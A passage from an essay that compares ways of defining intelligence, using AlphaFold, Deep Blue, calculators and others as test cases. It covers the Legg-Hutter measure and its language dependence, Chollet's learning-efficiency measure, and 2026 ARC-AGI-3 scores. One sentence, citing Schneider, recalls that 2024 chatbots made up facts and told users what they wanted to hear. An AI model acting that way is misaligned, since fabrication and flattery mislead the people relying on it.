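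Some other criterion must be keeping them out, but the paper doesn't state it. The most likely explanation is custom. AI researchers worked on chess and toy blocks, and by the time of the paper hardly anyone called arithmetic or compiling AI. If so, the AI effect has helped set the lowest boundary in the table. The criterion can't be learning, because people wrote Deep Blue's search and SHRDLU's rules by hand. Nor can it be that the work is easy for people, since translating a large program into machine instructions by hand takes skill and is very slow.

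The general half of the table has a similar entry at Level 0, Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes small jobs to human workers. Measured by its output, it can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as an ordinary person. It counts as "No AI" because people do the work, which is a fact about process. Block judges a two-way radio in the same way, since it gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end is talking.

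Morris and colleagues have a partial defence. They state the principle as a rule for defining AGI, and a calculator is nowhere near AGI whichever row it occupies. They also call the placement of examples approximate, and allow that research into the inner workings of models may one day make process-based measures practical. So they don't strictly contradict themselves. They use some other criterion to decide which systems count as AI, then rank those systems by capability. "Superhuman Narrow AI" therefore describes AlphaFold's performance, and anyone who cites it as a finding that AlphaFold is intelligent claims more than the paper supports.

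Weather forecasting shows how much the unstated criterion can affect a system's rating. The table includes no weather models, but forecasting centres run physics-based and learned ones side by side, and by capability both belong in the same row. If the physics-based model is instead classed with calculators because people wrote its equations, two programs that do the same job about equally well end up five levels apart.

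## How broad an ability must be

If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this contrast to argue that narrow programs lack range. They see intelligence as success across many different environments, so excellence in just one counts for little. This gives a reason not to call a chess engine intelligent, however it works internally. It also applies the same rule to the calculator and to AlphaFold, which the "Levels of AGI" table did not.

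It is hard to say what counts as a broad ability. A calculator can do any sum that fits its display, and AlphaFold accepts any protein sequence of manageable length, so each can solve a practically unlimited number of problems. Judging breadth therefore requires deciding which problems are really different from one another and how much each should count.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. They found that these definitions shared the idea of an individual achieving its goals in surroundings it doesn't fully know. They wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

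To make this exact, they describe every situation as an exchange of symbols. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. An agent that kept count would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

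An agent in this scheme is anything that turns what it has received so far into its next output, a much looser sense of the word than usual. All five test programs qualify. AlphaFold, for instance, receives a sequence and an alignment and returns coordinates, and an environment could reward it for their accuracy.

The score of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The set contains all the environments that a computer program could produce, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.

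K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K because a short loop prints it, whereas an irregular string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. The environment's weight is 2^(−K), which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

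The environments in E must be weighted unequally, because E is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. If a test question gives the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong.

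Deep Blue earns nearly the full reward in the chess environment. But a description of that environment has to cover the board, the moves and an opponent, and if the description took 1,000 bits, the environment's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. In all other environments, Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities. Legg and Hutter conclude that its score is very low. They place it below a crude learner, although Deep Blue would beat that learner at chess every time. The learner keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes that action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random.

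A chess program's score is very low but not zero, because chess contributes a little and some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that no agent can score zero because of such environments, not even a doorbell that only ever sends one signal. A positive score is therefore not a sign of intelligence by itself, and scores are informative only when compared.

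If we judge each tool by the task people built it for, a calculator is far more intelligent than AlphaFold by this measure. The measure gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, and an environment that sets sums and rewards correct answers must have a much shorter description than one that sets protein sequences and rewards correct structures. If the difference is 100 bits, the calculator's speciality gets about 10³⁰ times the weight of AlphaFold's. A defender of the measure can fairly reply that both tools are so close to the bottom that their order hardly matters. Even so, breadth does not explain why AlphaFold seems closer to intelligence than a calculator.

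### A ranking that depends on the language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In the formal theory, that language is a "reference machine", a universal computer that runs the descriptions. A toy case with three environments shows how much the choice of machine matters. Suppose a specialist earns a reward of 1 in environment C and nothing in A or B, while a generalist earns 0.5 in each of the three.

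| | K in language 1 | Weight | K in language 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 2 | 0.250 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Environment B | 3 | 0.125 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Environment C | 5 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.500 |
| **Specialist's score** | | 0.031 | | 0.500 |
| **Generalist's score** | | 0.203 | | 0.328 |

With both agents unchanged, the generalist scores more than six times as high as the specialist in language 1, but the specialist is ahead by about half in language 2.

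Language 2 is a valid choice, similar to a programming language with a built-in command for environment C. Any universal language can run programs from any other using a translator of fixed length, so switching languages changes K by at most that length. Computer scientists can ignore such a constant for many purposes, but here it appears in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can raise or lower a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

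Hutter, who had helped to invent the measure eight years earlier, proved with Leike that for any program there is a language in which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Their proof defines an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the chosen program would do, and gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. They then choose a language that gives this environment most of the weight, so any agent that departs from the program loses nearly all its reward. Even a program that does nothing can be rated as almost the most intelligent agent possible. Conversely, AIXI, a theoretical agent that earns the highest possible score in its own language, can score close to zero in another.

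Legg and Hutter had already conceded in their original 2007 paper that changing the reference machine can alter which of two agents is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple, and they reported that the ranking of their own simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

The best defence is that the troublesome languages are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves call theirs unnatural, and their calculations show how. Defining such a language within an ordinary one takes roughly as many extra bits as describing the favoured program, because the designer has to write that program, for example Deep Blue, into the language.

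That would settle the matter, but no one can say what makes a language natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the probabilities he was looking for turned out not to exist. One could also require short translations to and from some standard language, but then which languages count as natural would depend on the standard chosen.

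The reversal in the toy example shows that the score combines facts about the agent with a decision about what matters, which the formula doesn't settle. The specialist is equally narrow in both languages, since it succeeds in one environment out of three in each. Decathlon scores also depend on such a decision. In the mid-1980s the best totals of Daley Thompson and Jürgen Hingsen were within a point of each other, until new scoring tables put Thompson 15 points ahead. No sensible table would put a javelin thrower who can't run above either of them, but deciding which tables are sensible requires a judgment about what matters, as does deciding which languages are natural.

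One could avoid weighting environments by calling one agent broader than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this rule never ranks one agent above another. Whenever two agents would choose differently, some computable environment leads them to that choice, then rewards one option for ever and punishes the other for ever. By this rule a person is no broader than a chess engine, because some possible environment rewards exactly the answers the engine would give. Most people would ignore such environments, but they would then be judging which environments are worth succeeding in, and would need a reason for that judgement.

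Others have objected to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Protein structure and weather presumably have complexities well above 100, so even perfect success at predicting them would barely raise the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them.

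In practice, nobody can work out a real system's exact score, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a usable test has to approximate the score. The 2007 paper had suggested generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by the length of the program behind each environment.

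Legg and Hutter no longer rely on the measure so literally. Both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report uses the score mainly to examine what happens as the class of tasks widens. It adds that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the class to tasks of current and future human interest, either strictly or by giving those tasks more weight. AlphaFold would gain a great deal from this, since people care about protein structures and care very little about most short random programs, but it would still cover only one domain among thousands. The restriction would also make the measure depend on human interests, whereas Legg and Hutter valued their 2007 measure for not using human beings as its standard in any way.

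### Whether people are general

A person's score is also uncertain. Legg and Hutter thought people would do well in very simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and denies that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author. The paper argues that evolution equipped people for the tasks their survival depended on, such as moving about, seeing and planning. People find these tasks easy and seldom notice how hard they are. Machines, by contrast, played chess well long before they could walk, a pattern researchers call Moravec's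 paradox.

The paper argues that people do badly at tasks evolution did not prepare them for, and that they fail to notice because they compare themselves only with one another. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. A programmer can now write a program that plays far better than Carlsen without much difficulty, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

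LeCun had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025, and it started a public quarrel. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he thinks a general architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) could. He also thinks human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. In response to the chess example, he said that people may play less well than is possible, but they invented the game, along with science and the 747, using brains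 that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. People can't do that, and they can't adapt to every computable task either. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

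This answer seems right about what people can actually do, since nobody could work through AlphaFold's calculations by hand in a lifetime. Being able to run any computation also can't, alone, be what makes something broadly intelligent. A laptop that runs a chess engine can run any other program that fits in its memory, and nobody concludes from this that the engine is general.

Hassabis's point still partly holds when people are compared with narrow tools. With more time, more paper and a good teacher, a person can learn new kinds of task, whereas a chess engine with more time only searches deeper and doesn't start working on proteins. This difference remains even if people can do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues object mainly to the word "general" and don't really dispute the difference, since they credit people with an incredible ability to adapt within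 the range that evolution gave them.

Part of the disagreement also comes from not stating the level of performance required. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, so it depends on the level chosen. People's range includes chess and an enormous number of other things if they only have to play a sensible game, but it excludes chess, Go and long multiplication if they have to match the best machine. In his remarks about chess, LeCun assumes the machine's standard, whereas Hassabis is comparing what people achieve with what other animals achieve. AlphaFold covers only one kind of task at either level.

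Goldfeder and colleagues separately list the Legg-Hutter definition as infeasible. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single method works best on every problem. Legg and Hutter had answered this objection in 2007. The theorem treats all problems as equally likely, whereas their definition deliberately weights problems unequally. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for any one of them. This is a good reason not to try to build a machine that excels at everything, but it is a weaker objection to a scale, which can be useful even if every machine falls far short of the top.

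The paper urges AI researchers to embrace specialisation instead, with AlphaFold as its model of success. It argues that a system that had to fold laundry as well as proteins would probably not match a specialist at proteins unless it contained specialised parts. Some evidence supports this. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity, and some of the most capable language models send different inputs to different groups of parameters. If the paper is right, AlphaFold's accuracy depends partly on its narrowness, so its narrowness is a poor reason to think less of the program, though it doesn't make the program intelligent.

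### Many dimensions and no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the idea behind the Legg-Hutter measure but drop its numerical score. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to list or weigh them. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another model, about as plausible, could give a very different figure.

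This is the same reversal as in the toy case, but reached without mathematics, and it applies to ordinary tests as well as ideal ones. The number of tasks also depends on how one divides them up. Chess could count as one task or as several, such as openings and endgames.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that people are specialised. Human plans fail almost everywhere in the universe, including the deep sea and the inside of a star, and people can't detect electric fields in water as some fish do. They conclude that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with no sharp break between the two. They would drop the familiar sequence from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence. The separate columns for narrow and general systems in the "Levels of AGI" table would become two ends of a continuum.

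Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the intelligence of machines "strange". Familiar intelligence resembles our own in what it does or how it works, while strange intelligence combines strengths and weaknesses in a pattern we aren't used to. It may be superhuman at one thing and hopeless at something that looks easier. Like Chollet, they warn against inferring a machine's other abilities from one strength, as one might with a person. A language model's high score on an IQ test doesn't establish a broad set of humanlike abilities, and AlphaFold's accuracy on proteins doesn't suggest a talent for anything else. They also argue that a single absurd mistake doesn't prove a machine lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and are still considered generally intelligent.

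Their proposal develops an idea from the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) introduced the term "savant systems" for AI systems with extreme abilities and significant deficits. She was describing the chatbots of the time, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds but also made up facts and told users what they wanted to hear. She argued that such systems might surpass people without first resembling them, so anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning would miss what was happening.

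It is tempting to call AlphaFold a savant too, since its abilities are about as uneven as abilities can be. Schneider's usage doesn't support this. She describes the intelligence of chess and Go programs as "calculator-like" and contrasts it with that of chatbots, which can combine material from many subjects. A chatbot of 2024 had weak spots within a wide range. AlphaFold has no range within which to be weak, and it would be odd to say that it is bad at conversation. (The word has another drawback. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of the "savant", which has fed stereotypes about them.)

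On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, AlphaFold and the chess engine are probably intelligent, to a degree and in a narrow way. The main doubt is whether they have goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that an AI system's makers impose its goals on it, and they treat this as one of the things that make it strange, but not as disqualifying it. If imposed goals are enough, then a thermostat is intelligent too, and so is the calculator, because it uses the keys someone pressed to reach a correct sum. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that "even the simplest entity" able to use information to achieve goals will succeed in some environments.

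One could object that this counts far too many things as intelligent. If a thermostat is intelligent, calling AlphaFold intelligent tells us almost nothing about it. The usual reply is that many useful properties come in degrees and are trivial at the low end. A feather has some weight, for example, but the word "heavy" is still useful.

We can rank any two objects by weight, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel have given up a single ranking for intelligence. They can say that AlphaFold predicts protein structures and a thermostat can't, but they can't conclude that AlphaFold is more intelligent unless they also say which goals count for more. Their definition counts nearly everything as intelligent but provides no overall ranking.

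They have a partial answer. They concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Nearly all reasonable weightings give the same result when comparing a person with any of the five test programs, so the comparison isn't arbitrary, even though any exact figure would be.

A molecular dynamics program accepts any collection of atoms for which someone has supplied a force field, so it can handle drugs, membranes and water as well as proteins. That makes it broader than AlphaFold, although it is far less practical for finding a protein's folded shape. DENDRAL was useful only for the families of compounds that its rules covered. The calculator is very narrow if one counts its handful of operations, but it may be the broadest of the five programs if one counts its uses, which include working out bills, drug doses and the orbits of satellites.

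## Whether an intelligent system must learn

People keep learning new kinds of task, which none of the five test programs can do. Chollet thinks this is the difference that matters. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differ from that experience. If two people start chess knowing equally little and become equally strong, but one needs a hundred games and the other a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, as far as chess can show.

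### Chollet's formal measure

The measure separates a learner from what the learner produces. The learner practises a task and then writes a program, which Chollet calls a "skill program", that does the task from then on without the learner's help. In machine learning, the training algorithm is the learner and the finished network is the skill program. Slightly simplified, the learner's intelligence is

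I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the courses that bring the learner up to the required skill, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses about half its score.

The main idea is in the fraction at the end, whose three terms Chollet defines using Kolmogorov complexity, the measure Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. The definitions rely on the shortest program that does the task well enough. P, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the learner has before any practice. E, for experience, is the relevant information in each step of practice that the learner hasn't yet absorbed, added up over all the steps. Repeating a lesson therefore adds to E for a slow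 learner, who hasn't yet absorbed it, but not for a quick learner who took it in the first time.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the program still missing given the learner's starting state and the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. It is high when that rule is a poor guide to new cases. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In practice, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so one of the simplest rules is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true. The simple rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores the practice examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

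Some invented figures show how the fraction behaves. Three systems reach the same skill at the same task:

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner that needs every lesson five times | 0.10 | 4.50 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Program with 95% of the solution built in | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The makers of a calculator build in the whole solution. If we treat it as a learner anyway, its priors (P) are 1 and the generalization difficulty (GD) is 0, so it scores zero for arithmetic however fast and accurate it is.

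As with the Legg-Hutter measure, nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, and the score depends on a choice about which tasks matter, made here through ω. Chollet acknowledges that this choice is necessary and recommends human tasks as the reference. The formula also leaves out how much computation, time or energy the learner uses, though Chollet allows that others may want to add these.

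### Why a sorting program does not generalise

Chollet describes generalisation as handling situations that differ from earlier ones, and he grades it in four degrees. The lowest degree is no generalisation at all, as in a list-sorting program that has been proved correct. The program may sort a list that nobody has written down before, but this isn't generalisation, because the proof already covered that list and left no uncertainty about the result.

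Whether a sorting program generalises depends on whether we count its developers as part of the system. If we consider only the program, every list is new to it, and it sorts them all. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation. He cares more about developer-aware generalisation, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Without this stricter standard, developers could pass off their own knowledge as the program's ability. Sorting programs and calculators both fail it because their developers had already worked out how to handle every input.

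The next degree is local generalisation, or handling new cases of a familiar kind, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. DENDRAL's fragmentation rules and a chess engine's evaluation function belong here, because they are rules of thumb that have to work for molecules and positions their makers never saw. (Other parts of those programs don't generalise at all. DENDRAL's list of structures is complete by construction, and an engine that looks up an endgame in a table is in the same position as the sorting program.)

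The physics simulation is harder to classify. It generalises no more than a calculator does when it solves stated equations, but a little more when it makes a prediction about a real protein, because researchers fitted many of its constants to small molecules without proof that they would hold for large ones.

Chollet's paper predates AlphaFold 2, but the program fits his categories fairly easily. It shows local generalisation, even when its developers' knowledge is taken into account, because neither DeepMind nor the program had the structures to be predicted at CASP. This is a principled reason for treating AlphaFold differently from a calculator, and the criteria of performance and breadth did not provide one. But it is not a reason to rank AlphaFold above DENDRAL or the chess engine.

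None of the five programs reaches the two higher degrees of generalisation. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the makers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would qualify. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except living things.

### Training, adapting and taking up new tasks

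Some people say AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures, and others say it can't learn. Both are right, because "learning" can mean at least three things. Developers may fit a system's parameters to data before they release it. The system may adapt during use, so that recent events change how it handles later ones. Or it may become able to do a kind of task that nobody prepared it for.

AlphaFold learned only during training, and DeepMind fixed its parameters when training ended. The program feeds its output back in a few times while it works on one structure, but it carries nothing over to the next protein. The neural network that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions also learned only during training. A calculator doesn't learn at all, and neither did DENDRAL, although its companion Meta-DENDRAL derived rules from data. The physics simulation doesn't learn either. Researchers fitted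 its constants for a formula they had already chosen, and running the program changes only the positions and velocities of the simulated atoms.

In Chollet's scheme, the released AlphaFold is a skill program, so he would look for any intelligence in the training procedure that produced it. That procedure learned, but apparently not efficiently. It needed the results of decades of laboratory work and started from a network that DeepMind had designed around proteins, so both its experience (E) and its priors (P) were large. The general method of adjusting parameters to reduce error also works for chess and weather, but people have to choose the data, the network and the measure of error each time.

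### A model that has stopped learning

In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) denies that intelligence requires learning. Ng gives the example of a language model with fixed parameters and no randomness in its output. Ng holds that this model cannot learn but is still intelligent in a domain where it reliably answers questions correctly.

The paper defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples of it. Ng chooses a set of judges or tests and a tolerance ε, and calls a system "ε-intelligent" with respect to the concept if none of them separates its products from the given examples by more than ε. If the concept is "correctly solved calculus problem", a small program that follows fixed rules can do better than most people. Intelligence in this sense is specific to a concept. Pigeons can't write code, but after 15 to 30 days of training they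 have classified images of breast tissue as cancerous or not with up to 95 per cent accuracy, and Ng counts that as intelligence. Learning is then a change over time in how closely a system's products match the concept.

Ng's definition fits how we talk about experts, since we don't stop calling a surgeon intelligent when she stops getting better at surgery. But it also makes a calculator highly intelligent at sums. Ng accepts that systems relying on memorised answers or exhaustive lists can qualify, so Block's lookup machine would too. The definition even counts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. Anyone who rejected the argument from performance because it made calculators intelligent has the same reason to reject Ng's definition.

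Ng accommodates Chollet's measure by distinguishing "synchronic" capability, which is what a system can do at a given time, from "diachronic" capability, which is how well it moves on to new concepts. Ng argues that Chollet's measure assesses diachronic capability.

A person who can no longer form new memories, such as Henry Molaison, is a hard case for both views. On Ng's view, Molaison's synchronic capability survived and his diachronic capability shrank, which sounds right. But Ng would call him intelligent because he gave good answers on intelligence tests, and a calculator gives good answers too.

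Chollet's formal measure of intelligence doesn't require lasting memory, so it doesn't imply that Molaison lost nearly all his intelligence, even though he learned very few new facts in the 55 years he lived after the operation. To keep the mathematics simple, the measure assumes that a learner keeps nothing from one task to the next. Molaison could hold a puzzle in mind long enough to work out its rule, which is the kind of ability it measures. He would have scored badly only on tasks that take longer to learn than his memory could span. He could also acquire some lasting skills. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised.

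Molaison's case therefore counts against requiring lasting learning, but not against requiring a system to adapt during use. Someone who could not adapt even in that way could not follow a conversation. If such a person could recite correct answers to a fixed kind of question, many people would hesitate to call that intelligence. AlphaFold is closer to this person than to Molaison.

### Testing for learning with ARC-AGI

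Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to slide one shape until it touches another. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them. The puzzles draw only on knowledge that people probably have from birth or soon after, such as that objects still exist when hidden. People spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle.

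Narrow programs can still do well on ARC puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters, small by current standards, that its developers trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles but scored only about 17 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would expect this network to do anything except ARC puzzles, so a high score on them doesn't prove that a system is general.

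Large models may have practised as well. Some evidence comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests. Testers gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours, but its reasoning included the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games instead of fixed puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys to press or cells to click, and gets no instructions, not even about how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures. To check that two games were different, they asked whether one program could solve both in no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them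 finished.

For each completed level, the score compares the number of moves a capable first-time human player needed, h, with the number the machine needed, a:

score = (h / a)²

A machine that takes ten times as many moves as the person scores 1 per cent, and one that takes fewer moves gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. The score measures only part of what Chollet's formula requires. It uses moves as a rough measure of E, the experience a player gathers during the game, but doesn't include P, which for a language model covers everything useful it absorbed in training. The secrecy and novelty of the games are supposed to keep P small, but nobody measures it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out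 that the score penalises every wasted move but no amount of internal computation.

#### Scores from March to November 2026

The foundation reports results for two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same bare interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The launch scores come from conditions much like the standard setup.

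| Model | Results from | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2, as the foundation reported them in early December. Fable's other score is from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't list the setup. The setup was almost certainly the adapted one, because the table's figures for the two Astra models match their adapted scores.

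In about eight months the best standard score rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that the model wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked, in a shorthand it made up. Stored answers could hardly explain this, since the games used for scoring were not public. The best models no longer fit Chollet's 2019 comparison of deep learning systems to a table of stored situations. By his definition they now show some intelligence, at least in small games of this kind.

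The scores don't measure how efficiently the models learn if their training is counted. In May 2026, prior knowledge seemed to hinder them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that models kept mistaking the new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout. By July, prior knowledge may have been helping. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

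A definition of intelligence that included the cost of computation might put people well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The model's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. Chollet's formula leaves out such costs, so they don't lower the model's intelligence as he defines it.

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent in the setup that keeps only its notes and 100 per cent in the one that also keeps its reasoning. How efficiently the model learns therefore depends on the memory around it as well as on its parameters, just as a good notebook would have helped Molaison manage longer tasks.

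#### What the scores say about the definition

No test score can show that a definition of intelligence is true. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes up the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that such definitions are only more or less satisfactory. Carnap judged them by how well they match ordinary usage, how exact and simple they are, and how much further work they make possible. Chollet similarly says that he offers a useful definition, not the one true one.

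His definition has been useful because it led to a test on which language models made little progress for years, even as they grew much larger. That changed in late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering arrived. *ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark that clearly showed this change at the time. The definition is harder to apply exactly to real systems, because nobody can measure a large model's P. An enthusiast can therefore read the 2026 scores as efficient learning, while a sceptic can attribute them to enormous preparation, and both readings fit the formula.

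The scores do weaken Ng's example of the frozen language model. Models take these tests with fixed parameters but still get better at a game as they play it, because their record of earlier moves is part of the input for the next one. Removing the randomness from their output wouldn't stop this. Ng's frozen model could therefore still adapt during use, which is the kind of learning that Molaison kept. AlphaFold would be a better example of a system that performs well without being able to learn, but it is much less obviously intelligent.

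## Finding a pattern and understanding it

People hesitate to call AlphaFold intelligent partly because they suspect it has found a pattern in proteins without understanding them. Astronomy has an example of the difference. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict planetary positions very accurately. He couldn't correctly explain why planets move this way, and the ellipses were no help with other problems. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force between two masses a distance r apart. Kepler's ellipses, the tides and the flight of a cannonball all follow from it.

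Kepler could predict the planets' motions correctly, and Newton could also represent the mechanism that produces them, explain it, and reuse it on new problems. Programs can have one of these abilities without the others. The molecular dynamics simulation contains a mechanism because people wrote Newton's second law and a force field into it, but it can't explain why a protein folded or apply the same law to planets unless someone rewrites it. AlphaFold predicts folded shapes accurately but, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, doesn't explicitly derive them from a compact theory of folding. Training may still have produced something equivalent to part of such a theory, and researchers have begun to look for it.

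### The Chinese room and epistemic opacity

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no program understands anything merely by running. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out other characters, which are sensible answers to the questions. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle understands none of it, yet he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program.

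The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding, because his head might now contain an understanding of Chinese that he can't access, just as he can't access the processes in his head that recognise faces.

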